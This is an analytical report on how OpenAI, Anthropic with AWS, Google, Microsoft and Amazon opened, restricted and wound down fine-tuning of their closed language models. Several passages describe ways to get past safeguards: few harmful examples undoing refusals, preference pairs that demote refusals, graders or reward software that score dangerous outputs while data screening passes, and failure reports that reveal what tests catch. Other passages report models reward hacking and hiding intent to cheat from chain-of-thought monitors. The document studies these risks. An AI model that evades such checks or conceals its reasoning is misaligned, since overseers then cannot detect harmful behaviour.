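OpenAI first opened GPT-4o mini fine-tuning only to customers in usage tiers 4 and 5 and promised to extend access gradually to all tiers, according to the OpenAI post reproduced in LatestLY's *OpenAI Introduces Fine-Tuning for GPT-4o Mini* (2024). It had introduced the tiers to set how heavily each customer could use its models. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI makes GPT-4o Mini Fine-tuning Free* explains that a customer reached tier 4 after paying $250 and waiting at least 14 days from the first payment,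 and tier 5 after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days. A business could easily meet these requirements. They might deter someone who wants to open an account, train one harmful model and disappear, but OpenAI did not give that as a reason for restricting access.

Eligible customers paid nothing for their first two million training tokens a day until September 23. The law firm could have run one pass over its entire dataset every day for free. OpenAI made this offer within nine months of limiting access to fine-tuning for another model.

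On August 20, 2024, OpenAI opened both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to developers on all paid tiers. Training GPT-4o cost $25 per million tokens, or $135 for the law firm, and the first million tokens a day were free for about a month. OpenAI advised customers to choose it over GPT-4 because it was twice as fast, three times cheaper to train and more than ten times cheaper to run. (The last figure holds for input. Output had become six times cheaper.)

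In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI also announced "layered safety mitigations". For example, it would continuously run automated safety tests on tuned models and monitor their use for policy violations. The tests were an important addition because they can detect damage from data that looks harmless. Experiments in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* showed that the tests also had some effect in practice.

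Automation was probably unavoidable at this scale. By October 1, OpenAI was reporting that hundreds of thousands of developers had customized its models since GPT-4o fine-tuning began six weeks earlier. That was too many for staff to read an application from each one. In moving from the GPT-4 program to GPT-4o, OpenAI therefore also replaced its review of customers with tests of the models they produced, at least for ordinary fine-tuning.

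### Images, preferences and GPT-4.1

OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) announced that developers on all paid tiers could train GPT-4o on images as well as text. OpenAI said that 100 images could be enough to improve performance. Grab, a delivery and ride company in Southeast Asia, used 100 examples to teach the model to locate traffic signs and count lane dividers, and improved its lane counts by 20%. OpenAI kept the same price per token and again offered free tokens for a month. It repeated its two safeguards, automated tests and monitoring, and announced none designed for images.

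Preference fine-tuning followed on December 17, 2024, first for GPT-4o, with GPT-4o mini planned soon after. OpenAI (2024) charged the same price per training token as for supervised fine-tuning and set no new condition for access. It had tested the method with trusted partners, including the financial software company Rogo AI, which raised accuracy on its own benchmark from 75% to over 80%. OpenAI said nothing about safety in this part of the announcement. The method raises a new safety question because a customer could mark a refusal as the worse answer in every pair. Existing screening may well catch pairs in which the preferred answer is plainly harmful, but borderline requests, where each preferred answer is acceptable on its own, would be harder to screen.

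OpenAI extended the same self-serve arrangement to the newer GPT-4.1 family. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, all with the version date April 14, 2025, appear in its guide to supervised fine-tuning. By then, OpenAI was documenting its tests of finished models in much more detail than it had in 2024. If a model fails, OpenAI reports which categories it failed and suggests that the customer use this to choose areas for retraining. Honest customers need that information to repair a model, but it would also help a dishonest customer learn what passes the tests.

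The safety tests can change without notice. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses. The model failed OpenAI's safety tests, so the customer retrained with the same settings on an older dataset that had passed before, and that model failed too. A reply stated that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. The dataset sounds harmless, so this looks like a false alarm, but one complaint is not enough to tell how common such errors are.

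The steps from 2021 to 2025 were as follows.

| Date | Model and method | Who could use it | Safeguards announced |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Mid-2021 | Smaller GPT-3 models, supervised | All API users; form required for the largest model | Request to contact OpenAI before production |
| December 14, 2021 | GPT-3, supervised | All API customers | None |
| August 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, supervised | Any developer | Screening of training data |
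| November 6, 2023 | GPT-4, supervised | Chosen applicants already tuning GPT-3.5; $90 per million tokens | None specified |
| July 23, 2024 | GPT-4o mini, supervised | Tiers 4 and 5, after payments of at least $250 | None in the short announcement |
| August 20, 2024 | GPT-4o, supervised | All paid tiers, now also for GPT-4o mini | Automated tests of tuned models; monitoring of use |
| October 1, 2024 | GPT-4o with images, supervised | All paid tiers | Same as in August |
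| December 17, 2024 | GPT-4o, preference | Fine-tuning customers, with no new condition | None for this method |
| April 2025 or later | GPT-4.1, mini and nano, supervised | Self-serve | Tests in 13 categories, with failing models blocked |

### Why OpenAI loosened the restrictions

OpenAI did not explain why it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning after studies had shown how easily fine-tuning removed the refusals of its earlier models. In November 2023, it had tied wider access to improvements in quality and safety. When it launched GPT-4o fine-tuning in August 2024, it did not mention this condition or the studies. It presented the launch as a response to demand, calling GPT-4o fine-tuning "one of the most requested features from developers". It had already predicted in April 2024, in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*, that the vast majority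 of organizations would eventually have customized models.

According to OpenAI's announcements, several things had nevertheless changed. The quality problem looked smaller. A handful of partners had tested GPT-4o fine-tuning for a couple of months before the launch, and one of them, Cosine, used a tuned model to set a record of 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI chose this example to advertise the product, so it does not show what a typical customer gained. The new model was also much cheaper to train and run. OpenAI now tested tuned models as well as training data, which addresses part of Qi and colleagues' criticism of relying on screening alone.

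The new tests are the best available argument that OpenAI acted responsibly in opening these models to fine-tuning. However, OpenAI published no results showing how much of the damage the tests caught, and Egler and colleagues later got harmful models past its defenses. OpenAI may have decided, based on the tests, that the remaining risk was acceptable, but they do not show that fine-tuning had stopped weakening safety behavior.

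Safety seems not to have been the only obstacle to opening GPT-4, since OpenAI could otherwise have applied the new tests to it and opened it too. GPT-4 stayed in the experimental program, and OpenAI was still warning customers about its smaller gains after GPT-4o had become generally available. At some point OpenAI apparently stopped taking applications. A customer observed in *GPT-4-0613 is still listed as eligible for fine-tuning* that the model had disappeared from the list of choices and that there no longer seemed to be a way to apply. By then OpenAI had little commercial reason to open GPT-4, since GPT-4o did the same work for much less money. Customers who had been admitted could keep their tuned versions of GPT-4 until October 23, 2026, the shutdown date listed in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

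## Why were reasoning models kept out of supervised fine-tuning?

GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions are the newest models OpenAI has opened to supervised fine-tuning, and none of them is a reasoning model. The only reasoning model that customers could train without an invitation was o4-mini, a small model from April 2025. They could train it only by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers.

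| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement fine-tuning |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-4.1, mini and nano (not reasoning models) | Yes | No |
| o1 family | No | Selected partners, in a 2024 preview |
| o3 | No | No |
| o4-mini | No | Verified organizations, from May 2025 |
| GPT-5 | No | Reportedly a private beta |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | No |

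At first the exclusion affected customers little, because reasoning models were a separate product line and GPT-4o was still available for training. With GPT-5, OpenAI brought reasoning into its main line of models, and the exclusion then covered all its new flagships. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, the same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on November 17, 2026, 19 months after GPT-4.1.

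OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists the three GPT-4.1 models but no reasoning models, and it does not explain why. In the forum thread *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, a user suggested the reason is that OpenAI does not let customers train its reasoning models on chains of thought they have written themselves. This explanation is unofficial, but it points to a real technical difficulty.

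### Training on answers without the reasoning

Suppose the law firm wants to train a reasoning model on its 600 annotated leases. One clause raises the rent each year in line with inflation. A lawyer has marked it as unusual because a definition 30 pages earlier lets the landlord choose the inflation index. The training example contains the lease and the label "unusual", but not the lawyer's reasoning, which the model has to work out in its chain of thought.

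Let x be the lease, z the chain of thought and y the correct label. The probability that the model gives the correct label is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every chain of thought the model might write. The firm has x and y. Ordinary supervised training of a reasoning model also needs z, the text that comes between them.

The provider could leave the reasoning trace z empty. Each example would then train the model to go straight from lease to label, and after enough examples it might stop reasoning about leases.

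The provider could also let the model write its own chain of thought and train only the label that follows. In a hypothetical case, the model checks the definitions in 20% of its attempts and then gives the correct label 90% of the time. In the other 80%, it only skims the clause and is right 10% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. Because the model usually skims, it would mainly learn to answer "unusual" after reasoning that points to "usual". If this raised its success rate after skimming to 90%, the overall rate would also be 90%, and the training would look successful. But the model would still check the definitions in only 20% of its attempts, would probably fail on a lease with different wording, and would give answers that its chain of thought no longer explains.

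Reinforcement fine-tuning uses the same 600 labels to grade the model's own attempts. The model makes many attempts, and the grader rewards the 26% that end in the correct label. Careful reading makes up only 20% of all attempts but 69% of the rewarded ones (18 of the 26 percentage points), so training makes it more common. The other 31% of rewarded attempts are skims that reached the correct label by luck. Training reinforces these too, which is why OpenAI warns against tasks that a model can pass by guessing. If the grader gives 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is exactly P(y | x). This method therefore also makes the correct label more likely, but it can do so by improving the reasoning.

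According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, each example in its version of reinforcement training ends with a reference answer for the grader to use, whereas each example in supervised training ends with a reply for the model to imitate.

Reasoning can make up most of what a model writes, and a customer who has only questions and final answers has no examples of it. At one step of a real reinforcement job described in OpenAI's guide, the model wrote an average of 3,376 tokens per attempt, of which 3,330 were reasoning. The visible answer averaged about 46 tokens, or 1.4% of the text.

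None of this establishes how much reasoning ability a model would lose, and OpenAI gives no figures in its fine-tuning guides. The loss may depend on the task. A model that skipped its reasoning might sort customer emails by department just as well and cost less to run.

Supervised fine-tuning is still possible despite this difficulty. Google sells a version for Gemini that leaves out the thinking process, and customers can then turn thinking off or down. OpenAI could have done the same for models that can run without reasoning, but not for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TrustList, OpenAI's API rejects requests to that model with reasoning switched off.

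A provider could also generate the missing reasoning itself. It could have the model attempt each of the customer's questions, keep the attempts that reach the customer's answer, and use them, including their reasoning, as supervised examples. The customer would not need to see the chain of thought. This method would be slower than ordinary supervised training and similar in effect to reinforcement fine-tuning, so OpenAI may have seen little reason to sell both.

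### From the 2024 preview to o4-mini

McKay reports in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that OpenAI first showed reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2024, as an alpha research program with selected partners. According to the blog Image to Notes, one partner, Thomson Reuters, trained o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, for its legal assistant CoCounsel. A blog is weak evidence, but the choice would make sense because legal research often has answers that experts can check, and a company of that size can build a good grader.

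In May 2025 OpenAI opened the method to verified organizations, for o4-mini only. On the same day, it opened supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano to every paid tier. A new customer with a payment card could train the non-reasoning model immediately, but had to pass an identity check to train o4-mini. The check seems to have been easy to pass. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post for AI safety researchers, describes being accepted immediately after uploading pictures of an ID and a face.

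The technical conditions excluded more customers. Reinforcement fine-tuning requires a clear task with verifiable answers, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*. OpenAI advises customers to check whether qualified experts, working independently, reach the same answer, and to rethink the task if they don't. The method also doesn't help when the model already gets the maximum score on the task.

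On the other hand, the method needs little data. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and accepts up to 50,000. Training takes much more computing than the file size suggests, because the model has to generate everything it learns from. The job in OpenAI's guide ran for 20 steps. Its measurements imply that a single step took 12 minutes and involved 501 attempts and about 1.7 million tokens of reasoning.

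Early customers reported gains. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reports that Milo improved correctness on complex scheduling tasks by 25 points and SafetyKit raised its content moderation score from 86% to 90%. These success stories from launch partners are little evidence of how often the method failed. OpenAI also offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their training datasets to help improve future models.

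OpenAI also warns that a model may learn to "reward hack", or score highly without being correct. If a law firm's grader gave credit for citing a definition, the model might learn to cite one for every clause. OpenAI advises customers to inspect the model's answers to a representative set of prompts before using it.

OpenAI never extended the method to its stronger models on its own platform, apart from a reported private beta for GPT-5. In June 2026 its public guide still listed only o4-mini, and by then OpenAI had told customers that it would add no further models.

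### Copying, monitoring and safety training

The missing reasoning is a problem for supervised fine-tuning and much less of one for reinforcement fine-tuning, so it accounts well for OpenAI's decision to sell the second but not the first for its reasoning models. Three other explanations are worth testing against the same decision.

OpenAI may have withheld supervised fine-tuning to stop competitors from copying its models' hidden reasoning and training their own models on it. When it introduced o1 in September 2024, it named competitive advantage among its reasons for not showing the raw chain of thought. Applying that reason to supervised fine-tuning is conjecture, and it fits rather badly, because a customer who uploads questions and answers sees no more of the model's reasoning than before. A dishonest customer might try to train the model to repeat its reasoning in the visible answer,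 but could also attempt this with a grader that rewards long, step-by-step answers.

OpenAI also allows some copying between models. Its guide to supervised fine-tuning explains how to collect answers from GPT-4.1 and use them to train GPT-4.1 mini, a technique called distillation. The copy stays on OpenAI's servers and earns the company money. OpenAI's model page, *o4-mini*, lists distillation as unsupported. This could reflect a fear of copying, but distillation relies on supervised training, so it may just follow from o4-mini's exclusion from supervised fine-tuning.

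Secrecy probably does matter indirectly. Because OpenAI hides the model's raw chain of thought, the law firm's lawyers cannot correct the mistakes in it and upload complete examples that include the reasoning.

Another concern is that fine-tuning could make the chain of thought useless for monitoring. A developer can read it, or have another model read it, for signs that the model is planning to cheat or deceive. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI argued that this works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, and that it therefore could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought. OpenAI stated this principle about its own training and does not cite it in its guides as a reason to limit what customers may train, so the link to the restriction is an inference.

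Research supports this worry. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model for revealing in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Some of Wang and colleagues' misaligned models showed a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning, which was a useful warning to anyone who read it. That warning would be missing if a model had learned to answer without reasoning, and the reasoning would be misleading if the model had learned to answer against it, as in the lease example.

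Reinforcement fine-tuning also changes the chain of thought. OpenAI says the method reinforces the chain of thought behind higher-scored responses, and that a model may learn to reach the same reward with fewer reasoning tokens. A shorter chain of thought leaves less to monitor. In OpenAI's example, the graders score only the final answer, so they don't directly reward or penalize the wording of the reasoning. This probably harms monitoring less than training on customers' own chains of thought would. Concern about monitoring is therefore a good reason for OpenAI to keep customers from writing the reasoning themselves, but a weaker reason to refuse supervised training on final answers while allowing graders.

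Finally, supervised fine-tuning might undo safety training that works through reasoning. In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which trains its o-series models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. If a customer's data taught such a model to skip its reasoning, the model might also skip the rules, even if the data contained nothing harmful. This explanation of OpenAI's motive is also conjecture.

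The experimental support is indirect. Wang and colleagues found that safety training gave o3-mini some protection under reinforcement learning but made no clear difference in their supervised experiments. Those experiments used GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, so the contrast could come from the training method or the model. A better test would train the same reasoning model on one task with each method, then compare its refusals, honesty and acceptance of oversight, with reasoning switched on and off.

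Even if supervised fine-tuning turned out to be riskier, reinforcement fine-tuning would not be safe by default. OpenAI screens the training and test files, but in this method the customer specifies much of the desired behavior in the grader. A file of harmless medical questions could pass this screening and still produce a harmful model if the grader gave high scores to dangerous answers. Tests of the finished model would then have to catch the problem. Wang and colleagues similarly made o3-mini misaligned by rewarding wrong answers.

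The explanation based on missing reasoning is the best supported. It follows from how the two methods work, and it predicts that OpenAI would offer reinforcement fine-tuning for reasoning models but not supervised fine-tuning. It does not explain why OpenAI declined to sell the weaker product with a warning, as Google does, and it cannot explain why OpenAI did not extend reinforcement fine-tuning beyond o4-mini. Concerns about monitoring and safety may have contributed to both decisions.

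### The end of self-serve fine-tuning at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI announced it was winding down its whole fine-tuning platform. It closed the platform to new customers immediately and to inactive customers from July. Remaining active customers can create new training jobs through January 6, 2027. Tuned models keep working after that date until OpenAI retires their base models.

Fine-tuning ended earlier for reasoning models. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and all its tuned versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026, and Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warned customers two weeks beforehand that the list included fine-tuned models. The November menu on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* page puts the guides to supervised and preference fine-tuning under "Legacy APIs" and no longer includes one for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI also scheduled a November 30 closure for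 its Evals platform, which it had connected to reinforcement fine-tuning so that customers could follow a model's progress.

The remaining customers have few models left to train. GPT-4.1 nano was also on the October list. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions will be removed from the API on January 14, 2027. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day could use the result for about a week. OpenAI gave three months' notice of this shutdown, although in August its policy committed it to at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance required a faster timeline.

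Large customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date, as OpenAI says dedicated capacity may be available for purchase in some cases. It refers developers to its sales team and does not specify whether this includes tuned versions. Everyone else has to move to a newer model. OpenAI suggests replacing tuned o4-mini with GPT-5.6 Terra and tuned GPT-4 with GPT-5.5, but it does not offer fine-tuning for either replacement.

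OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. OpenAI did not mention safety in the quoted text.

This reason is convincing for many uses of supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI lists four kinds of task for which the method works best, including producing a specific format and correcting failures to follow instructions. If a model can do both from a prompt, fine-tuning it for them is unnecessary. The law firm might find that GPT-5.5, given a page of guidance and a few annotated clauses, performs as well as a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

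This explanation is less convincing for reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI recommended for complex work such as medical diagnosis and finding relevant passages in case law. Better formatting does not help much there, though better reasoning in the newer models may. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. In Voss's view, a few companies, such as the AI coding companies Cursor and Cognition, train models by reinforcement learning more than ever, using their own specialists and computers, while most others improve the prompts and software around a model instead. Voss and Sawers both work for companies that sell tools for this second approach, but their account is compatible with OpenAI's. If they are right, the customers who most wanted reinforcement fine-tuning were also the ones best able to do without OpenAI's platform.

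Some customers suspected another cause, a shortage of computing power. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one suggested that OpenAI had given up on fine-tuning until it had computing power to spare. This is plausible because reinforcement fine-tuning requires a lot of computing power, but it is still conjecture.

Demand remained in some places. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) called o4-mini one of the most popular models for reasoning-intensive work and made its cheaper training tier available for the model. A month later, as OpenAI was closing its platform to new users, Microsoft widened access to reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5.

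## Why is some fine-tuning sold only through cloud platforms?

OpenAI will stop accepting training jobs on its own platform on January 6, 2027. After that, anyone who wants to fine-tune a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Amazon will have to use a cloud platform. These platforms rent computers and storage to businesses and also host AI models, sometimes for other developers. From the start, Anthropic left the fine-tuning of its Claude models to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sold it through a service called Bedrock.

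In this arrangement, Anthropic developed Claude, AWS trained and hosted each customer's version, and the customer supplied the data. This division of work could make fine-tuning safer, because a developer can choose a careful host and a host may know its business customers well. It could also mean that nobody watches closely because each party relies on the others to do so.

### Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock

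At first, customers could fine-tune Claude only with a lot of human help. In early 2024, AWS began taking customers through its Generative AI Innovation Center, a team of AWS scientists and engineers. AWS offered to define the task and evaluation criteria with the customer, fine-tune the model on the customer's data, and work with Anthropic's scientists to align the result. Companies applied through their AWS account teams. Under this program, people who understood the model also knew who each customer was and what it wanted.

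Later that year the two companies turned the program, which had been a joint project with specialists, into a product. During the preview, which began on July 10, 2024, customers still had to request access from their account team or through a support ticket. From November 1 they could start a job themselves on Bedrock's website, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*.

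Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the Claude 3 family, was the only model customers could fine-tune. Anthropic recommended it as a cheap replacement for its larger models, Sonnet and Opus, on specialized tasks. When Anthropic trained Haiku to moderate internet forum comments as a demonstration, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6% and each query needed 85% fewer tokens. Sorting comments into fixed categories suits supervised fine-tuning well, so other customers should not have expected gains this large. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, reported 73% more positive feedback on its support agents' responses after it adopted a tuned Claude.

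Neither company explained in its launch announcement why customers could not train Sonnet or Opus. Cost is a likely reason, because AWS made a separate copy of the base model for every customer, and a small model is cheaper to copy, train and run. The companies may also have been cautious, since a harmful version of a weaker model can do less damage.

Customers could train Haiku only in AWS's Oregon region and only on text. They had to supply between 32 and 10,000 examples, each shorter than 32,000 tokens, which is roughly 24,000 words, or 80 pages, by the rule of thumb in AWS's sample data. The law firm's 600 leases would have fitted easily at 3,000 tokens each, although a long lease with many schedules might have been too big. A firm that had to keep its clients' documents in Europe could not have used the service. None of these limits would have stopped an attacker, who could easily have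 written 32 harmful examples. Ten had been enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

When a customer fine-tuned Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the training data stayed in the customer's AWS environment, according to Anthropic. AWS kept the tuned weights. Only the customer could use them, and had to rent dedicated capacity on Bedrock to do so. The customer therefore never held a copy of Claude, and Anthropic did not have to collect confidential files from thousands of businesses.

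Anthropic published only one sentence about safety, stating that its fine-tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". It did not describe the technique or any test. AWS wrote about data security in its launch post but not about harmful outputs. By then, OpenAI had at least announced automated safety tests for its customers' models.

Anthropic's claim may well have been true for most customers, and the company may have mixed examples of refusals into the customers' training data. But this remedy only partly worked in Qi and colleagues' experiments, so "preserves" is a strong word to use without evidence. The experiments described earlier all used OpenAI's models or models with public weights, so they do not show how well a fine-tuned Claude kept its safety behavior.

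The best documented reason for selling Claude tuning through AWS is commercial. In late 2024, Amazon doubled its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion, and Anthropic named AWS its primary partner for training future models. At the same time, Amazon announced that AWS customers would get early, temporarily exclusive access to fine-tuning on new Claude models. This exclusivity gives businesses a reason to buy Claude from AWS rather than from Anthropic or another cloud company. Tuning through AWS also suits customers who already keep their data there and would rather not send it elsewhere.

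### The end of Claude tuning

Amazon's announcement suggested that AWS customers would be able to fine-tune successive new Claude models, but this did not happen publicly. Claude 3 Haiku is the only Claude model on AWS's list of models for fine-tuning. The others are Amazon's own models and Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. AWS also sells reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, but *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists no Claude models, only Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two models with public weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B.

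Customers could not fine-tune the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they could copy some of its skill into Claude 3 Haiku. AWS had advised them to use Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write or improve their training examples for Haiku. Anthropic then offered an automated version of this, called distillation, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher and Claude 3 Haiku as the student. In *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic promised accuracy close to Sonnet's on specific tasks at Haiku's price and speed. In the same post, it announced a faster version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and described the older Haiku as a previous-generation model.

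The gap widened in October 2025, when Claude Haiku 4.5 arrived on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. In the same month, AWS began letting customers further train models they had already customized. A company with a fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku could therefore keep improving a model from March 2024, but it could not fine-tune Haiku 4.5.

Even that option ended in 2026. On March 10, Claude 3 Haiku entered the Legacy state in Oregon, and under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on a legacy model. Existing tuned versions kept running for six more months, but from June 10 Anthropic could raise the price, and customers who left the model unused for 15 days risked losing access. On September 10 the model reached its end of life in Oregon, and requests to it now fail unless the customer has a private arrangement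 with Anthropic.

Some descriptions of the market missed this change. AWS's list of tunable models still included Claude 3 Haiku in July. In an article about OpenAI's withdrawal in May, Tessl, which sells AI coding tools, wrote that Claude on Bedrock still offered managed fine-tuning, although AWS had closed it to new jobs two months before. By December 2026, no public service let customers train a Claude model. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports that other companies cannot fine-tune the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. That is right about Claude but too broad for OpenAI, because Microsoft still lets customers train OpenAI's models.

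It is unclear why Anthropic and AWS never offered fine-tuning for a newer Claude. Their commercial deal explains why AWS was the only seller, but it makes the lack of a successor harder to explain. Amazon had good reason to want one, so the decision was probably Anthropic's. Anthropic may have had safety concerns or too little spare computing power, or it may have found, like OpenAI, that customers could get what they needed from a prompt.

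### Google's move to its cloud platform

Google both develops and hosts Gemini, so it does not need a partner. It sells Gemini through the Gemini API, a simple interface for developers, and through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. Developers could once fine-tune a model through either, but by August 2025 only Vertex AI still offered fine-tuning.

Google offers supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini on Vertex AI. In May 2026, Tessl listed Gemini on Vertex AI among the remaining managed services.

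Safety is an unconvincing explanation for the move, because Google held the weights before and still holds them, and it could have run the same checks on both services. Its notice to developers suggests that it retired the last tunable model in the Gemini API without preparing a replacement.

For the customer, the main difference is the setup. The law firm would need an account with Google's cloud business and would have to choose an adapter size and a training location in the United States or Europe. A business with its own technical staff can do this easily. A student, a hobbyist, or someone who wanted to train a harmful model on a whim might give up, but a determined attacker would not. Completing the setup also gives access to reinforcement fine-tuning, which gives more influence over how the model reasons than imitation does.

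### Microsoft's separate rules for OpenAI's models

Microsoft fine-tunes and hosts models that OpenAI developed. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also sold fine-tuning itself, so customers could often fine-tune the same model under either Microsoft's rules or OpenAI's.

In 2026, OpenAI wound down its fine-tuning platform, while Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and widened access to it for GPT-5. Customers may therefore still be able to fine-tune a model through a cloud platform after its developer stops selling the service. Microsoft earns hosting fees from tuned models and also sells storage, security and other software to the customers who use them, so it could find a service worth keeping even if that service is too small to interest OpenAI.

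After its safety checks, OpenAI names the categories in which a finished model failed, whereas Microsoft records only whether the customer may deploy it. Microsoft's approach gives an attacker less help, but the law firm would learn only that its lease model had failed, not what to fix.

Microsoft checks training data for four categories of content, none of which covers the kind of insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Microsoft would therefore have to catch the problem in its simulated conversations with the finished model. Those conversations might reveal that the model had become openly hateful or violent, but they are less likely to reveal that it had become dishonest.

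### Nova Forge, where Amazon widened access

Amazon went in the opposite direction with Nova, its own family of closed models. In July 2025 it expanded the ways customers could train three of them, Nova Micro, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, on its AWS service SageMaker AI. AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and continued pretraining, in which a model trains on large amounts of the customer's text by learning to predict it, much as it did in its initial training.

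Nova Forge followed on December 2, 2025, and gave customers access to checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* lists checkpoints from the pretraining, mid-training and post-training phases. Pretraining gives a model its general knowledge of language and the world, mid-training usually continues this with more carefully chosen data, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The services described so far start from a model that has been through all three phases.

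AWS argues that ordinary fine-tuning comes too late, because a finished model is hard to steer toward a specialized field. A customer who continues pretraining on its own documents alone runs into a different problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses general skills as it learns the new material. Nova Forge's remedy is to mix the customer's data with data that Amazon has selected. If a share λ of the training examples comes from Amazon, the training reduces, in simplified form,

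error = (1 − λ) × (error on the customer's data) + λ × (error on Amazon's data)

When λ is zero, training does not penalize the model for getting worse at everything outside the customer's field. A larger λ protects the model's general skills but leaves less of the training for the customer's subject.

AWS says this mixing significantly reduces forgetting and helps preserve safety benefits, but it gave no figures at the launch. The claim fits Qi and colleagues' finding that adding refusals reduces the damage from harmful data but does not undo it.

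An early checkpoint that has not been through post-training has probably not yet learned most of its refusals, so the customer has to add safety behavior. In ordinary fine-tuning, the customer only has to avoid damaging the safety behavior already there. Amazon provides a Responsible AI Toolkit for this, which AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes as a way to align a model with Amazon's guidelines during training and to moderate its answers in use. How safe the model is will depend a good deal on how carefully the customer uses the toolkit.

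Nova Forge customers can also run reinforcement learning with reward functions in their own environment. AWS gives the example of chemistry software that scores a model's molecular designs, and one of the first customers was Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug company. This is a sensible use, but it means AWS can't see how the outputs are scored. A customer could pair harmless prompts with software that rewards toxic molecules. Checking the training file would not reveal this, so AWS would have to notice it in the finished model or in how the customer used it.

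Amazon keeps the weights of models trained through Nova Forge, even though AWS describes it as "open training". AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* explains that checkpoints go into storage that the service manages and encrypts with its own keys. Customers can evaluate the model there or run it on Bedrock. They have much more influence over the training than Bedrock customers had with Claude, but they cannot move the resulting model to another host.

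The service costs $100,000 a year, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Amazon Steps Forward*. The price included early access to Nova 2 Pro, then the strongest Nova model. This would be absurd for the law firm, which could have trained GPT-4o on its leases for $135. Booking.com was another early customer, according to Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025). So was Cosine, the coding company that OpenAI had used to advertise GPT-4o fine-tuning the year before.

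To subscribe, a customer's administrator adds a label to an account role and then sends a request through the SageMaker website. The label controls which of the customer's own staff can manage the subscription and is not a security check on the customer. AWS's instructions do not list criteria for accepting a request. The annual fee probably keeps out more people than the request does.

Amazon reviews customers more closely when they want looser content rules. Since October 2025, AWS has let organizations with an approved business use adjust settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, according to its *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). Controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed, and the adjustable settings are available only for the first-generation Nova Lite and Nova Pro. AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* says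 customers have to ask an Amazon account manager whether their business qualifies. The criminal defense practice whose witness statements might fail Microsoft's fixed screening could ask Amazon whether it qualifies for looser settings.

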